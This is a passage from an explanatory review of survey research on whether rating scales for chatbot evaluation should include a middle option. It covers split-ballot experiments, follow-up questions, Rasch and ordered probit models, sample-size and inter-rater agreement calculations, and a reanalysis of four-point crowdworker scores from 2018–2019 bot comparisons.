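| Cronbach's alpha | Same people | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Variation explained by one trait | Different people | 39.3% | 36.4% |
| Variation explained by one trait | Same people | 40.9% | 38.0% |

The largest gap was on the persistence scale, where one trait explained 27.7% of the variation with five options and 18.3% with four, though different people answered each version. For urgency, the tendency to act rashly, the four-option version did slightly better.

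To check validity, Kankaraš and Capecchi correlated each scale with facts and opinions that personality should help to predict. The two versions gave similar results. With five options, nine of the 12 scales correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.43 against 0.36 for extraversion), but the correlation between sensation seeking and job satisfaction was weaker (0.09 against 0.17). People reported their life and job satisfaction in the same questionnaire, so these tests are weaker than a comparison with, for example, an employer's records.

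The same study includes evidence that some people use the midpoint to avoid giving their real answer. Kankaraš and Capecchi fitted a statistical model that estimates how likely people at each level of a trait are to pick each option. On all 12 scales, people were most likely to choose the midpoint at levels between those typical of "disagree" and "agree", as expected if they use it to express a middle position. But midpoint answers carried the least information on the honesty and agreeableness scales, which cover lying, cheating and treating others with respect. Johns would predict this, since people may have something to hide on these questions.

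Based on the two groups he found, Johns recommends offering the midpoint on obscure topics, where many people have no basis for an answer and removing it harms validity by forcing them to make something up. He recommends leaving it out on controversial topics, because too many people would use it to hide their opinions. A six-turn chat with a bot isn't obscure to a worker who has just had it, and it is rarely controversial, so neither recommendation clearly applies. A worker might still hesitate to give a harsh score if they thought the researchers paying them had built the bot.

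Wang and Krosnick (2020) compared scales with and without a middle option in six telephone surveys, using four types of question. Leaving out the middle option lowered data quality for questions that contrast two conditions, where the middle answer is "about equally", and for questions where it is "fair". For bipolar questions with the middle answer "neither good nor bad", keeping the option and then asking people who chose it whether they leaned one way produced slightly better data, but the gain was only marginally significant. Removing the middle option never improved the data for unipolar questions. This last result is the most direct evidence on a question like ConvAI2's about enjoyment, and it does not support using four points there.

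### Four options against five, or even against odd

Comparing a four-point scale with a five-point one changes both whether raters have a midpoint and how many options they have. Fewer options make answers coarser, whichever option is missing, because people with somewhat different opinions have to give the same score.

Simulations isolate this second effect, since simulated respondents don't get tired or hide their views. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, Lozano and colleagues (2008) generated answers from samples of 50 to 500 simulated people on scales with two to nine options. Reliability and validity rose with each added option. The researchers recommended four to seven options, since quality fell off below four and hardly improved beyond seven. Some of the small advantage that Kankaraš and Capecchi found for five options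 may therefore come from adding an option, rather than from its being a midpoint. Their data can't separate the two effects, because they had no six-point version. Dalal and colleagues tested a six-point version, and it performed best, but only at fitting an ideal point model.

Preston and Colman (2000) used a task closer to a chatbot rater's. They asked 149 people to rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, on scales of every length from 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. The scales with two, three and four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and discriminating power, which is how well a scale separates people with different opinions. The poor results for both three and four points suggest that the small number of options mattered more than whether there was a midpoint. A researcher who wants to avoid a midpoint could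 lose less precision by using six options instead of four.

An eye-tracking study by Chen and colleagues, which Kankaraš and Capecchi describe, also suggests that the midpoint matters less as the scale gets longer. People needed a neutral option on a scale of about five points, but it made little difference on a nine-point scale. Presumably the options next to the centre of a long scale are mild enough for a neutral person to choose.

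### From survey respondents to people who rate chatbots

Most questions in these experiments are bipolar and are about people's opinions or personalities, whereas crowdworkers rate a chat they have just read or taken part in. Someone with no view on foreign aid may never have thought about it, but a worker with no view of a chat that ended two minutes ago probably didn't pay attention or can't weigh its good and bad parts against each other. Chatbot raters are therefore likely to have no opinion less often, and mixed feelings more often, than the respondents in these experiments.

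The early experiments withheld the middle option less strictly than a web form does. Interviewers didn't mention it to the second half of the sample, but they recorded it if someone volunteered it. A crowdworker using a four-point form can't choose it at all. The early results therefore describe people who were easily steered away from the middle, while the people most attached to a neutral position stayed there in both versions. A four-point form makes those people pick a side too, though they have the least reason to prefer either.

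The wording of the middle option also differs. "Keep the laws the same as now" is a policy that someone can support. Sturgis and colleagues doubt that findings about such options apply to "neither agree nor disagree", which someone with no opinion could also truthfully choose. An unlabelled 3 out of 5 for a chat is even vaguer.

Crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, may also score dozens of conversations or replies in a row, whereas a survey respondent might answer questions for 20 minutes, once. A worker on their fortieth reply may well choose the midpoint carelessly, so the survey results could understate the problem that Kulikov and colleagues had in mind. On a four-point scale, though, the same worker might carelessly choose a 3, which looks like a mildly favourable verdict and is harder to spot than a long run of midpoints.

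The main obstacle to applying survey findings to chatbot ratings is that the two fields measure different things. Survey researchers want to tell people apart, so they count a question as reliable when the same person keeps giving the same answer, even if that person always chooses the middle out of habit. Chatbot researchers want to tell bots apart, so they treat such habits as rater bias and try to remove them. A midpoint could therefore raise reliability in a survey by letting cautious people answer consistently, without helping anyone decide which of two bots is better. It could also do the reverse, because letting workers accurately rate a bot as mediocre makes that bot easier to distinguish from a good one. To find out which happens, researchers would have to test both scales on the same set of bots.

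## Studies of why people choose the middle option

Split-ballot totals can't distinguish people with a middling view from people avoiding the question, but researchers can ask those who chose the middle option what they meant. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith did this for *Middle alternatives revisited* (2014), using a survey of 3,113 people in Britain to look for "hidden don't knows", meaning midpoint answers from people who have no opinion.

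### Hidden don't knows

In April and May 2008, interviewers asked each person one of three questions, assigned at random. The questions were about satisfaction with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers. The researchers picked these topics because they expected many people to have no opinion on them. Each question came with a card showing five options, with a "neither/nor" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it if someone volunteered it.

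Everyone who chose the midpoint then had to say why. They could answer "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue", or neither. People who chose neither explained themselves in their own words, and most of them turned out to have no opinion. The table shows the results before and after the researchers added those explanations, as percentages of the people who chose the midpoint.

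| Topic | Chose the midpoint | View in the middle | No opinion | View in the middle, with explanations added | No opinion, with explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 of 1,029 | 16% | 65% | 18% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 of 1,031 | 13% | 66% | 13% | 84% |
| GM foods | 289 of 1,053 | 25% | 53% | 26% | 69% |

About 5% of the sample were neutral about the European Commission, though 30% appeared to be. Moving the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle category also changed the results of a statistical model of satisfaction with the Commission. Before the move, men and people interested in politics were significantly more favourable, but afterwards neither difference was significant. Some of that change comes from having fewer people in the model (479 instead of 735). The estimated effect of political interest hardly changed, while the gap between men and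 women shrank by more than a third.

Sturgis and colleagues found that, among people with no opinion on the Commission, 46% of those who had chosen the midpoint were fairly or very interested in politics, against 30% of those who had said "don't know" at once. If people used the midpoint to save effort, the opposite should have been true, with the least interested choosing it most. The researchers' explanation is that people who think they ought to have a view are embarrassed to admit that they lack one. The pattern was similar for GM foods, but for nanotechnology the difference was not statistically significant.

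A simpler explanation is that people chose the midpoint because the card didn't offer "don't know", but a test found little evidence for this. In October 2008, the researchers put two of the questions to a new sample of 2,084 people and printed "don't know" on the card for a random half. On the European Commission, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but the share choosing the midpoint hardly changed (25% without the option, 24% with it). The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On GM foods, "don't know" stayed at 22%, and the midpoint fell from 28% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

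Sturgis and colleagues advise survey designers to keep a midpoint, because the minority of respondents who hold a middle view would otherwise have to misreport it. They doubt that "neither/nor" is the right label, because it is ambiguous, and recommend either adding a follow-up question, despite the cost, or finding a clearer label.

The size of the problem probably depends on the topic. The researchers describe their three questions as limiting cases and expect fewer hidden "don't know" answers on familiar subjects. They also had no outside measure to show that the corrected answers were more accurate. The follow-up relies on self-report, so someone with a vague but real middling view might say "I don't really have an opinion" because it sounds more modest.

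### People who don't lean either way

Another way to find out what a midpoint answer means is to ask people who choose it whether they lean towards one side. This follow-up is part of a method called branching, which splits a rating into two easier questions. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, first asked Americans whether they approved of George W. Bush's handling of his job, disapproved, or did neither. People who took a side then said how strongly they felt. Those who did neither said whether they leaned towards approving, leaned towards disapproving, or didn't lean.

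To find out which follow-up questions were worth asking, the researchers built scales of three to nine points from the answers and tested how well each scale predicted related opinions. For example, they asked people how many billions of dollars the government should have spent on the military and checked how closely the figure tracked approval of Bush. They used four surveys, conducted online, by telephone and face to face between 1989 and 2006.

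Malhotra and colleagues found that asking people who took a side how strongly they felt improved predictions every time, and that three degrees of strength worked better than two. Asking people in the middle whether they leaned towards a side never helped, and in one telephone survey it made predictions significantly worse. The researchers conclude that people who placed themselves at the midpoint "belonged there". Most people with a slight preference had already picked a side in the first question.

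The researchers also tried counting leaners together with people who held a mild opinion on the same side. The combined scale predicted no better in any of the surveys. A four-point scale similarly groups people who would have chosen the midpoint with people who have a mild preference, but it also assigns a side to those who would have said they didn't lean at all.

This result and the British finding that most people at the midpoint had no opinion answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people at the midpoint secretly favour one side, while Sturgis and colleagues tested whether they have an opinion at all. Someone who has never thought about the European Commission doesn't lean, so asking which way they lean would not correct their score. They probably also have middling views on related matters, which a middle score would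 predict well enough. The topics differ too, since far more Americans had a view on their president than Britons had on nanotechnology.

Neither result gives much support to removing the midpoint. If people who choose it have no hidden preference, because their view is neutral or they have no view, forcing them to pick a side adds noise. Branching may not be worth the trouble for other purposes. *Satisfied With Your Satisfaction Scale?* reports a later test in which branching was no more valid than an ordinary bipolar question, though it takes two questions instead of one.

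### Reasons in people's own words

A follow-up question with ready-made answers limits what people can say. Nadler, Weston and Voyles (2015) used an open-ended question to ask participants what they thought a midpoint meant. The most common answers were "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure", "neutral", "equal/both" and "neither". Only some of these describe a position between two sides.

The same participants rated 28 statements in one of three formats: four options, five options with "neither" in the middle, or four options followed by "no opinion". On every statement, people chose "neither" more often than "no opinion". The researchers suggest that choosing a midpoint looks more respectable than admitting to no opinion. But people would choose "neither" more often even if everyone answered honestly, because those with a neutral view can choose "neither" and have no reason to choose "no opinion".

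*Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales* (Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson, 2019) reports a larger study from the University of Gothenburg's SOM Institute, which runs opinion surveys in Sweden. The researchers asked 9,056 members of an online panel to rate two proposals, having more wolves in Sweden and raising unemployment benefits, on a scale from "very good" to "very bad". A random half of the panel also had a "don't know" option. Anyone who chose the middle then explained why in a text box.

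The researchers counted two reasons as showing a true middle position: seeing points on both sides, and wanting things to stay as they are. On wolves, 27% of the people at the midpoint gave only these reasons, while 61% gave only other reasons, such as knowing too little or finding the issue unimportant. When a "don't know" option was offered, the figures were 35% and 54%. On unemployment benefits, adding that option raised the share giving only true middle reasons from 35% to 46%. The "don't know" option therefore removed some of the noise from the midpoint but left most of it.

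People might plead ignorance about any answer when asked to justify it, so in a second study the researchers asked everyone to explain their choice, not only those who had chosen the midpoint. Without a "don't know" option, 48% of those who chose the midpoint on wolves mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with at most 4% of those at any other point. This is good evidence that the midpoint attracts people who don't know. The panel members typed their answers online, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer can't be the only reason people hide that they don't know, and crowdworkers filling in a web form may hide it too.

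### What a statistical model can detect

When researchers can't ask for reasons, they can check whether people use the middle option as if it lay between its neighbours. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, describes the choice between one option and the next one up as

log(chance of the higher option / chance of the lower option) = person − statement − threshold.

Here "person" means how much of the measured trait someone has, and "statement" means how hard the statement is to agree with. The threshold is the point where two neighbouring options are equally likely. A five-point scale has four thresholds, which should rise from one end of the scale to the other.

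Suppose the four thresholds between the options on a five-point scale are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. Someone whose trait level matches the statement then has a 42% chance of choosing the middle option and a 26% chance of choosing each option next to it. If the two inner thresholds swap places, giving −2, 0.5, −0.5 and 2, the middle option's chance falls to 21% and the chance of each option next to it rises to 35%. The middle option is now disordered, because it isn't the most likely answer at any trait level. "Disordered" sometimes also refers to a stricter fault, in which the people who choose the middle option don't have trait levels between those of the people who choose the options on either side.

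In *Rating Scales in Survey Research*, Bradley, Peabody and colleagues (2015) fitted the model to about 1,600 first-year American university students' ratings of 13 statements about their readiness for academic work. The scale had "not sure" in the middle, but this was not clearly the most likely answer at any level of readiness. When the researchers treated "not sure" answers as missing, each of the four remaining options was clearly the most likely answer at some level. They conclude that a neutral middle category distorts the data too much for meaningful measurement.

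The results don't fully support that conclusion. The students who chose "not sure" had an average readiness of 0.32, between −0.21 for "disagree" and 1.04 for "agree", so the option was in the right place even though it was rarely the most likely choice. Dropping it barely changed how hard each statement was to agree with. "Not sure" also describes doubt, so it is a poor test of a neutral option. In Kankaraš and Capecchi's data, where the label was "neither agree nor disagree", the middle option worked largely as intended, though less well on sensitive topics. *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories* reports that a well-defined group of people preferred the neutral option on nearly two-thirds of the items examined, and recommends including it.

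Bradley and colleagues also deleted the "not sure" answers afterwards instead of giving students a four-point scale, on which those students would have had to agree or disagree. In chatbot research, the closer equivalent to this deletion is a separate button for workers who can't judge, with their answers left out of the average.

### How the label changes the meaning

A unipolar midpoint, such as "moderately", indicates an amount. Höhne and Krebs (2020) explain in *Mismatching middle options* that bipolar midpoints come in at least two kinds. "Neither/nor" suggests indifference, meaning a neutral position or no position. "Partly/partly", a common option in German questionnaires, suggests ambivalence, meaning positive and negative feelings at once.

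People may not notice the difference between a middle option labelled "agree moderately" and one labelled "partly/partly". In a smartphone survey, Höhne and Krebs asked 1,641 Germans five questions about ambition, randomly assigning each person one of these labels on a scale from "agree strongly" to "agree not at all". The share of people choosing the middle option differed significantly on only one question (41% against 36%). Reliability was almost identical, though the "partly/partly" group agreed slightly more overall.

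The wording of the middle option can make a large difference to how many people choose it. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, asked 4,679 members of a German panel to describe their own personalities. For the statement "I tend to criticize others", 41% chose the middle when it was "it depends" and about 26% when it was "neither/nor". People who behave differently on different occasions can accurately answer "it depends" but not "neither/nor". The other labels on the two scales also differed slightly, so the middle label may not account for the whole gap.

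*The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* describes how researchers tested a German translation of a questionnaire on hospital patients. Some patients said that some staff respected them and others did not. They wanted to choose the middle option, but it was labelled "undecided", and one patient objected that he had a clear opinion. The researchers changed the label to "partly", and the next group of patients had no trouble with it. In *The Functioning of Central Categories Middle Level and Sometimes*, Hernández, Espejo and González-Romá (2006) found that options explicitly labelled as lying in the middle stayed in the right order on every item they tested. This supports the advice to try a new label before removing the midpoint.

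### Reasons behind a middling chatbot score

A chatbot rater could choose 3 out of 5 for any of the reasons in the table. A "cannot judge" button beside the scale would record no score.

| Reason | What a four-point scale records | Would a "cannot judge" button catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality: some replies were good and others bad | A 2 or 3, as if every reply had been slightly bad or slightly good | No, because the worker has a judgement |
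| Can't check the facts | A guess, perhaps based on how confident the bot sounded | Yes, if the worker is willing to use it |
| Didn't read closely | Any score | Rarely, because using it could reveal the lack of effort |
| Average throughout | A 2 or 3, neither of which is accurate | No, and it shouldn't |
| The question doesn't apply to the chat | Usually a 2 or 3 | Yes |

A four-point scale hides all five reasons, because the researcher sees only an ordinary score. With a midpoint, a researcher who sees many 3s at least knows that something needs explaining. For mixed quality, the remedy is to ask about smaller pieces of the conversation, as Kulikov and colleagues did when they had workers mark individual exchanges as good or bad.

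Hidden "don't knows" should be rare on a question like ConvAI2's about enjoyment, since people generally know whether they enjoyed a chat. They are more likely when workers have to judge whether a bot's medical or legal claims are correct. A worker may feel they ought to know, as the politically interested people in Britain did, or fear that researchers will reject work with too many unanswered questions.

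For the same reasons, adding a "don't know" button may not be enough. At most 3% of people chose "don't know" on Stefkovics and Höhne's personality questions, although few people lack an opinion about themselves.

Workers may also choose the midpoint when a question doesn't apply, for example when a form asks whether the bot got its facts right after a chat about pets and hobbies. Kulas, Stachowski and Haynes, in *Middle response functioning in likert-responses to personality items*, found that people used the midpoint for statements that didn't apply to them, even when the instructions implied that they should skip those statements. This misuse did not harm reliability or validity in their studies. It could still matter to chatbot researchers, because a bot that rarely made factual claims would collect midpoint ratings for accuracy that didn't reflect how accurate it was.

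A follow-up question would separate most of the reasons for choosing the middle option, though careless workers are the hardest to catch with any set of options. Researchers could ask only the workers who chose 3 out of 5 whether the chat was average, good in parts, or hard to judge. This would take little time. In Malhotra and colleagues' online survey, asking people at the midpoint which way they leaned added about eight seconds to a set of three questions. A four-point scale doesn't allow this follow-up because the researcher can't tell which of the workers who chose 2 or 3 would have picked the middle.

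## A worked calculation of what removing the middle does to a comparison

In this invented example, workers chat with one of two bots and rate how boring or interesting they found it on a five-point scale. Bot A gets 5%, 15%, 40%, 30% and 10% of answers from the lowest option to the highest, and bot B gets 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The means are 3.25 and 3.00, so workers found A slightly more interesting.

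Now the researcher removes the middle option, which 40% of workers chose for each bot. The effect depends on what those workers do instead.

- **Even split:** They are truly neutral, so half choose "a little boring" and half "a little interesting".
- **Hidden lean:** They had a preference and divide between the same two options as the other raters of that bot did. Twice as many of A's other raters found it interesting as found it boring, so two-thirds of A's midpoint workers choose "a little interesting". B's other raters were evenly divided, so its midpoint workers are too.
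- **All positive:** They all choose "a little interesting".

Survey experiments have found that when the midpoint is removed, the people who would have chosen it sometimes split in proportion to the other answers and sometimes lean towards the favourable side. The table gives the percentage choosing each option, then the mean and variance of the scores, with options numbered 1 to 5 on the five-point scale and 1 to 4 on the four-point scale.

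| Version | Bot | Very boring | A little boring | Neither | A little interesting | Very interesting | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five options | A | 5 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 3.25 | 0.988 |
| Five options | B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.00 | 1.200 |
| Even split | A | 5 | 35 | – | 50 | 10 | 2.65 | 0.528 |
| Even split | B | 10 | 40 | – | 40 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.650 |
| Hidden lean | A | 5 | 28.3 | – | 56.7 | 10 | 2.72 | 0.503 |
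| Hidden lean | B | 10 | 40 | – | 40 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.650 |
| All positive | A | 5 | 15 | – | 70 | 10 | 2.85 | 0.428 |
| All positive | B | 10 | 20 | – | 60 | 10 | 2.70 | 0.610 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For bot A with five options, it is 0.05 × (1 − 3.25)² + 0.15 × (2 − 3.25)² + 0.40 × (3 − 3.25)² + 0.30 × (4 − 3.25)² + 0.10 × (5 − 3.25)² = 0.9875.

### How many ratings each version needs

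A smaller gap between the means doesn't by itself make a comparison harder, because the scores on a shorter scale also vary less. What matters is the gap relative to the variance. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of ratings needed per group. For 80% power at the 5% level it comes to

n = 15.7 × average variance / (difference in means)².

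At the 5% level, the test would wrongly find a difference in 5% of experiments if the bots were equally good. With 80% power, it would detect a real difference of the assumed size in 80% of experiments. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 and 0.842 are the points on a standard normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounds it to 16 to make it easier to remember.

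With five options, n = 15.7 × 1.094 / 0.25², or about 275 ratings per bot. The last column below gives the power with 100 ratings per bot, the number the ConvAI2 organisers collected.

| Version | Difference in means | Average variance | Ratings needed per bot | Power with 100 ratings per bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five options | 0.250 | 1.094 | 275 | 39% |
| Even split | 0.150 | 0.589 | 411 | 28% |
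| Hidden lean | 0.217 | 0.577 | 193 | 52% |
| All positive | 0.150 | 0.519 | 362 | 31% |

A four-point scale needs about 30% fewer ratings than a five-point scale if the workers who chose the midpoint had a preference they weren't reporting, but about 50% more if they were neutral and split evenly. If they all choose the positive side, it needs about 32% more, and Bot B, which was exactly neutral on the five-point scale, scores 2.70, above the four-point scale's centre of 2.50.

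These figures assume that each rating comes from a different worker and that the researcher compares plain averages. Real scores may also be more spread out than the even split here, which has a standard deviation of about 0.77. See and colleagues' enjoyment scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.86. With that much spread, detecting a difference of 0.15 would take more than 500 ratings per bot.

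### When four options gain power

In this example, the difference in means on the four-point scale is

0.15 + 0.4 × (a − b),

where a and b are the shares of A's and B's midpoint workers who move to the positive side. If the shares are equal, the difference is 0.15 whether everyone turns positive, everyone turns negative or they toss a coin. Four options therefore gain power only if midpoint answers conceal a real lean and the lean is more favourable for the better bot. If half of B's midpoint workers choose the positive side, four options need fewer ratings than five only when more than about 58% of A's do.

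Researchers sometimes assume that such a lean exists. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) suggest that people who study robots may want to offer a neutral option when asking about trust before people have met the robot, and remove it afterwards, because by then people should have come to trust or distrust it. The same reasoning would apply to a worker who has just finished a chat, but someone can know a bot well and still find it mediocre.

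### Agreement by chance

Researchers often judge a rating scale by how often two raters give the same answer, and this figure tends to rise when a scale has fewer options. If raters pick at random and use all options equally, two of them agree 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 25% of the time on a four-point one. Raters can therefore appear more consistent on a four-point scale even if their judgement has not improved.

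James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews measures that correct for this. The simplest, known as S, assumes that raters use all the options equally:

S = 1 − k × (1 − P) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of options and P is the share of cases in which two raters agree. If P is 40%, S is 0.25 with five options and 0.20 with four. Agreement on the four-point scale would have to reach 43.75% to be as good as 40% on the five-point scale.

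Raters rarely use all options equally. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, accounts for this by calculating chance agreement from how often each rater picks each option. If two raters answered at random, choosing each option as often as the invented workers did across both bots, they would agree 27% of the time with five options and 36% with four, once the middle answers are split evenly. Agreement could then rise from 40% to 47% without any improvement in kappa.

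Basic kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 4 the same as one between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close, which suits ordered scores. James also describes Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle ordered scores and also missing ratings, which helps when each crowdworker sees only a few chats. All these measures need at least two people to judge the same conversation. Workers usually score only their own chats, so a researcher would have to ask other people to read the transcripts.

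### Treating the steps as equal

The averages above assume that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Chatbot ratings are ordinal data, meaning the scores have an order but no known distances between them. Researchers who average them treat them as interval data, in which the steps are equal.

On a bipolar scale without a midpoint, the assumption of equal spacing is most doubtful at the middle step, which runs from a mildly negative to a mildly positive view. If the researcher numbers the four options 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead, the even split again gives means of 3.25 and 3.00. The number of ratings needed drops from 411 to 375, which is still 100 more than with five options. The extra 100 are needed because neutral workers have to guess. They make up 40% of workers, and each moves one point up or down from the centre, which adds 0.4 to the variance.

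Unequal steps between ratings can also change which bot scores higher. Suppose users are divided over bot C, with 25%, 10%, 20% and 45% choosing 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the shares for bot D are 5%, 25%, 55% and 15%. C has the higher mean, 2.85 to 2.80. If the step from 3 to 4 is worth only half a point, D has the higher mean, about 2.73 to 2.63.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking whether a result depends on the spacing between options before comparing averages. The check uses the share of workers who chose each option or a lower one, leaving out the top option, where the share is always 100%. If one bot's share is never above the other's, that bot is at least as good however the options are spaced. With five options, bot A's shares are 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, and bot B's are 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, so A is at least as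 good as B. With four options, bot C's shares are 25%, 35% and 55%, and bot D's are 5%, 30% and 85%, so neither is clearly better. Real samples also vary by chance, and the paper includes a statistical test that allows for this.

Many researchers treat ordinal scores as if the steps between them were equal. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data made this assumption. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert" and analysed ordinal data did the same. They also show that this practice can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups. Some statisticians defend averaging, arguing that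 ordinary tests still work well, particularly for totals of several questions. That defence is weaker for an overall chat score, which comes from a single question.

### Ordered probit

Ordered probit is a model that drops the equal-steps assumption. It treats each worker's opinion as a point on a continuous line that the researcher can't see. Thresholds divide the line into sections, one for each option, and the worker picks the option for the section where their opinion falls. The researcher estimates the thresholds from the data, so the sections can have different widths. The formula is

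chance of option k = Φ(t_k − m) − Φ(t_(k−1) − m),

where m is the bot's average position on the line, t_k is the threshold between option k and the next one up, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. The lowest option has no threshold below it and the highest has none above it, so the formula uses 0 and 1 for the missing terms.

If bot B is at m = 0, the first two thresholds are −1.28 and −0.52, because 10% of its workers chose the lowest option and 30% chose one of the lowest two. The other two thresholds are 0.52 and 1.28. With bot A at m = 0.25, the model predicts that 6%, 16%, 39%, 24% and 15% of its answers will fall in the five options, from lowest to highest. The invented figures were 5%, 15%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The fit is good except at the top, where more people called A a little interesting than B, but no more called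 it very interesting. The basic model can't represent this because it assumes that a better bot shifts opinions equally at every threshold. It also assumes that opinions are equally spread out for every bot, which is wrong for a bot like C that divides its users. Syiem and Velloso describe extensions that relax both assumptions.

In a tutorial on these models, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) use a real question with no midpoint, which asked whether the US government should fund stem-cell research. The options were "definitely not fund", "probably not fund", "probably fund" and "definitely fund". For the 272 respondents with moderate religious beliefs, the thresholds estimated from the counts are about −1.33, −0.70 and 0.64, so "probably fund" covers a range of opinion about twice as wide as "probably not fund".

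The model can also predict ratings without a midpoint if we assume that every midpoint worker leans slightly and would pick the side of zero on which their opinion falls. With A at 0.25 and B at 0, 53% of A's midpoint workers would choose the positive side, against 50% of B's. That is well below the 58% above which four options need fewer ratings than five. The researcher would need about 290 ratings per bot with four options and 275 with five, so leans this slight don't make up for the loss of an option.

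### How much the choice of analysis matters

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested the models on simulated ratings of machine-written text, based on real data that included crowdworkers' ratings of chatbot replies. In an earlier study of statistical power, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues had treated such scores as normally distributed, which they called "an imperfect assumption". Howcroft and Rieser found that ordered probit always had more power than the interval model, and that it did about as well with 50 texts as the interval model did with 100.

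Their simulation somewhat favours ordered probit because they generated the ratings from that model. The gain also depends on how the ratings are distributed. For bots like A and B, whose scores are fairly symmetrical, averaging loses almost no power even if ordered probit describes the workers perfectly. Similarly, *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of live captions, says the two approaches should give similar results when ratings have little skew and don't pile up at the ends of the scale. That condition may be harder to meet on a four-point scale, where half the options are ends.

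Some researchers report both averages and the results of a model with estimated thresholds. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated how well labels described concepts inside a model, on a scale of 1 to 5. Labels written by a language model averaged 3.98, and labels written by people averaged 3.50. In the threshold model, the language model's labels had 2.38 times the odds of a higher rating. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose a related model for scores given by AI judges, which estimates both the thresholds and how strict each judge is. Kulikov and colleagues also correct for generous and harsh workers, but their correction keeps the steps between ratings equal.

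None of these models can repair the even split, because they treat neutral workers' guesses as slight opinions.

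## What ratings collected from crowdworkers and users show

The best-known four-point chatbot scores come from 2018 and 2019, when bots were far weaker than today's. Kulikov and colleagues trained their bots on about 10,000 short conversations. In one published chat, a bot told a worker "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking", and the worker gave the conversation 3 out of 4. These scores are too old to measure the quality of current chatbots, but they are still useful for seeing how raters used the scale and how small a difference between two bots it could detect.

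### Three search strategies, about 50 chats each

Kulikov and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a reply. Greedy search adds the most likely next word at each step. Beam search keeps the five most promising partial replies and extends them side by side. Iterative beam search, which the researchers devised, runs beam search 15 times, each time avoiding replies similar to those explored in earlier runs. Of the 41 workers who took part, some chatted with another person for comparison. The last column of the table gives the average, corrected for generous and harsh workers, and its uncertainty.

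| Chat partner | Conversations | Raw average | Standard deviation | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 50 | 2.56 | 0.98 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 51 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 49 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Person | 53 | 3.62 | 0.71 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

The largest raw gap between two strategies is 0.24. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment, is

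√(0.98² / 50 + 0.90² / 49) ≈ 0.19.

The 0.24 gap between the strategies is about 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good strategies would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time. The researchers would have needed about 240 conversations per strategy, nearly five times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.24. The gap between people and the best bot, 0.82, is about five standard errors, so 50 conversations were enough to tell a person from a bot. These figures are approximate because many workers scored several chats.

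Kulikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that greedy search lags well behind. The workers also marked individual exchanges, rating 45% as good with greedy search, 58% with each kind of beam search and 76% with people. These marks add only limited support for the conclusion, because they come from the same workers and chats as the overall scores.

### Correcting for generous and harsh workers

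Some workers who scored greedy search gave clearly higher averages than others. If generous workers happened to talk to one strategy more often, it would look better than it was. The researchers' remedy, which they call Bayesian calibration, starts from assumptions about bots and workers and updates them with the scores. It has four lines, in which "~" means "comes from" and the second number in each normal distribution is its standard deviation:

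1. μ_i ~ Uniform(1, 4)
2. M_i ~ Normal(μ_i, 1)
3. B_j ~ Normal(0, 1)
4. S_ij ~ Normal(M_i + B_j, 1)

M_i is the quality of bot i, μ_i is the centre of the likely range of M_i before anyone has scored the bot, B_j is worker j's bias, and S_ij is the score worker j gives bot i.

Suppose the researchers already knew that a bot's quality was 2.5, and a worker gave it a 4. The score is 1.5 too high, either because the worker is generous or because this particular chat went well. The model splits the excess evenly and estimates the worker's bias at 0.75. With more chats, generosity becomes the likelier explanation. The estimate is

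n / (n + 1) × average excess,

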